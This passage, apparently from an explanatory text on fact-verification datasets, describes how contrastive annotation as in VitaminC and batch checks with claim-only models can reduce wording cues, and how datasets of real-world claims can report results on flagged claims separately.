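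A new annotation project can prevent much of the problem. Annotators can start from two pieces of evidence that disagree and write a claim for each, as they did for VitaminC, so that negations and other wording habits occur equally often with both labels. NEI claims need evidence that is related to the claim but neither supports nor refutes it. Schuster and colleagues received VitaminC's annotations in weekly batches and checked samples of each. Training a claim-only model on every batch would reveal new cues while there is still time to change the instructions.

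This design doesn't suit claims collected from politicians or social media, because contrasting evidence would usually have to be invented. A dataset of such claims can keep its real claims and evidence and report results on the flagged claims separately.
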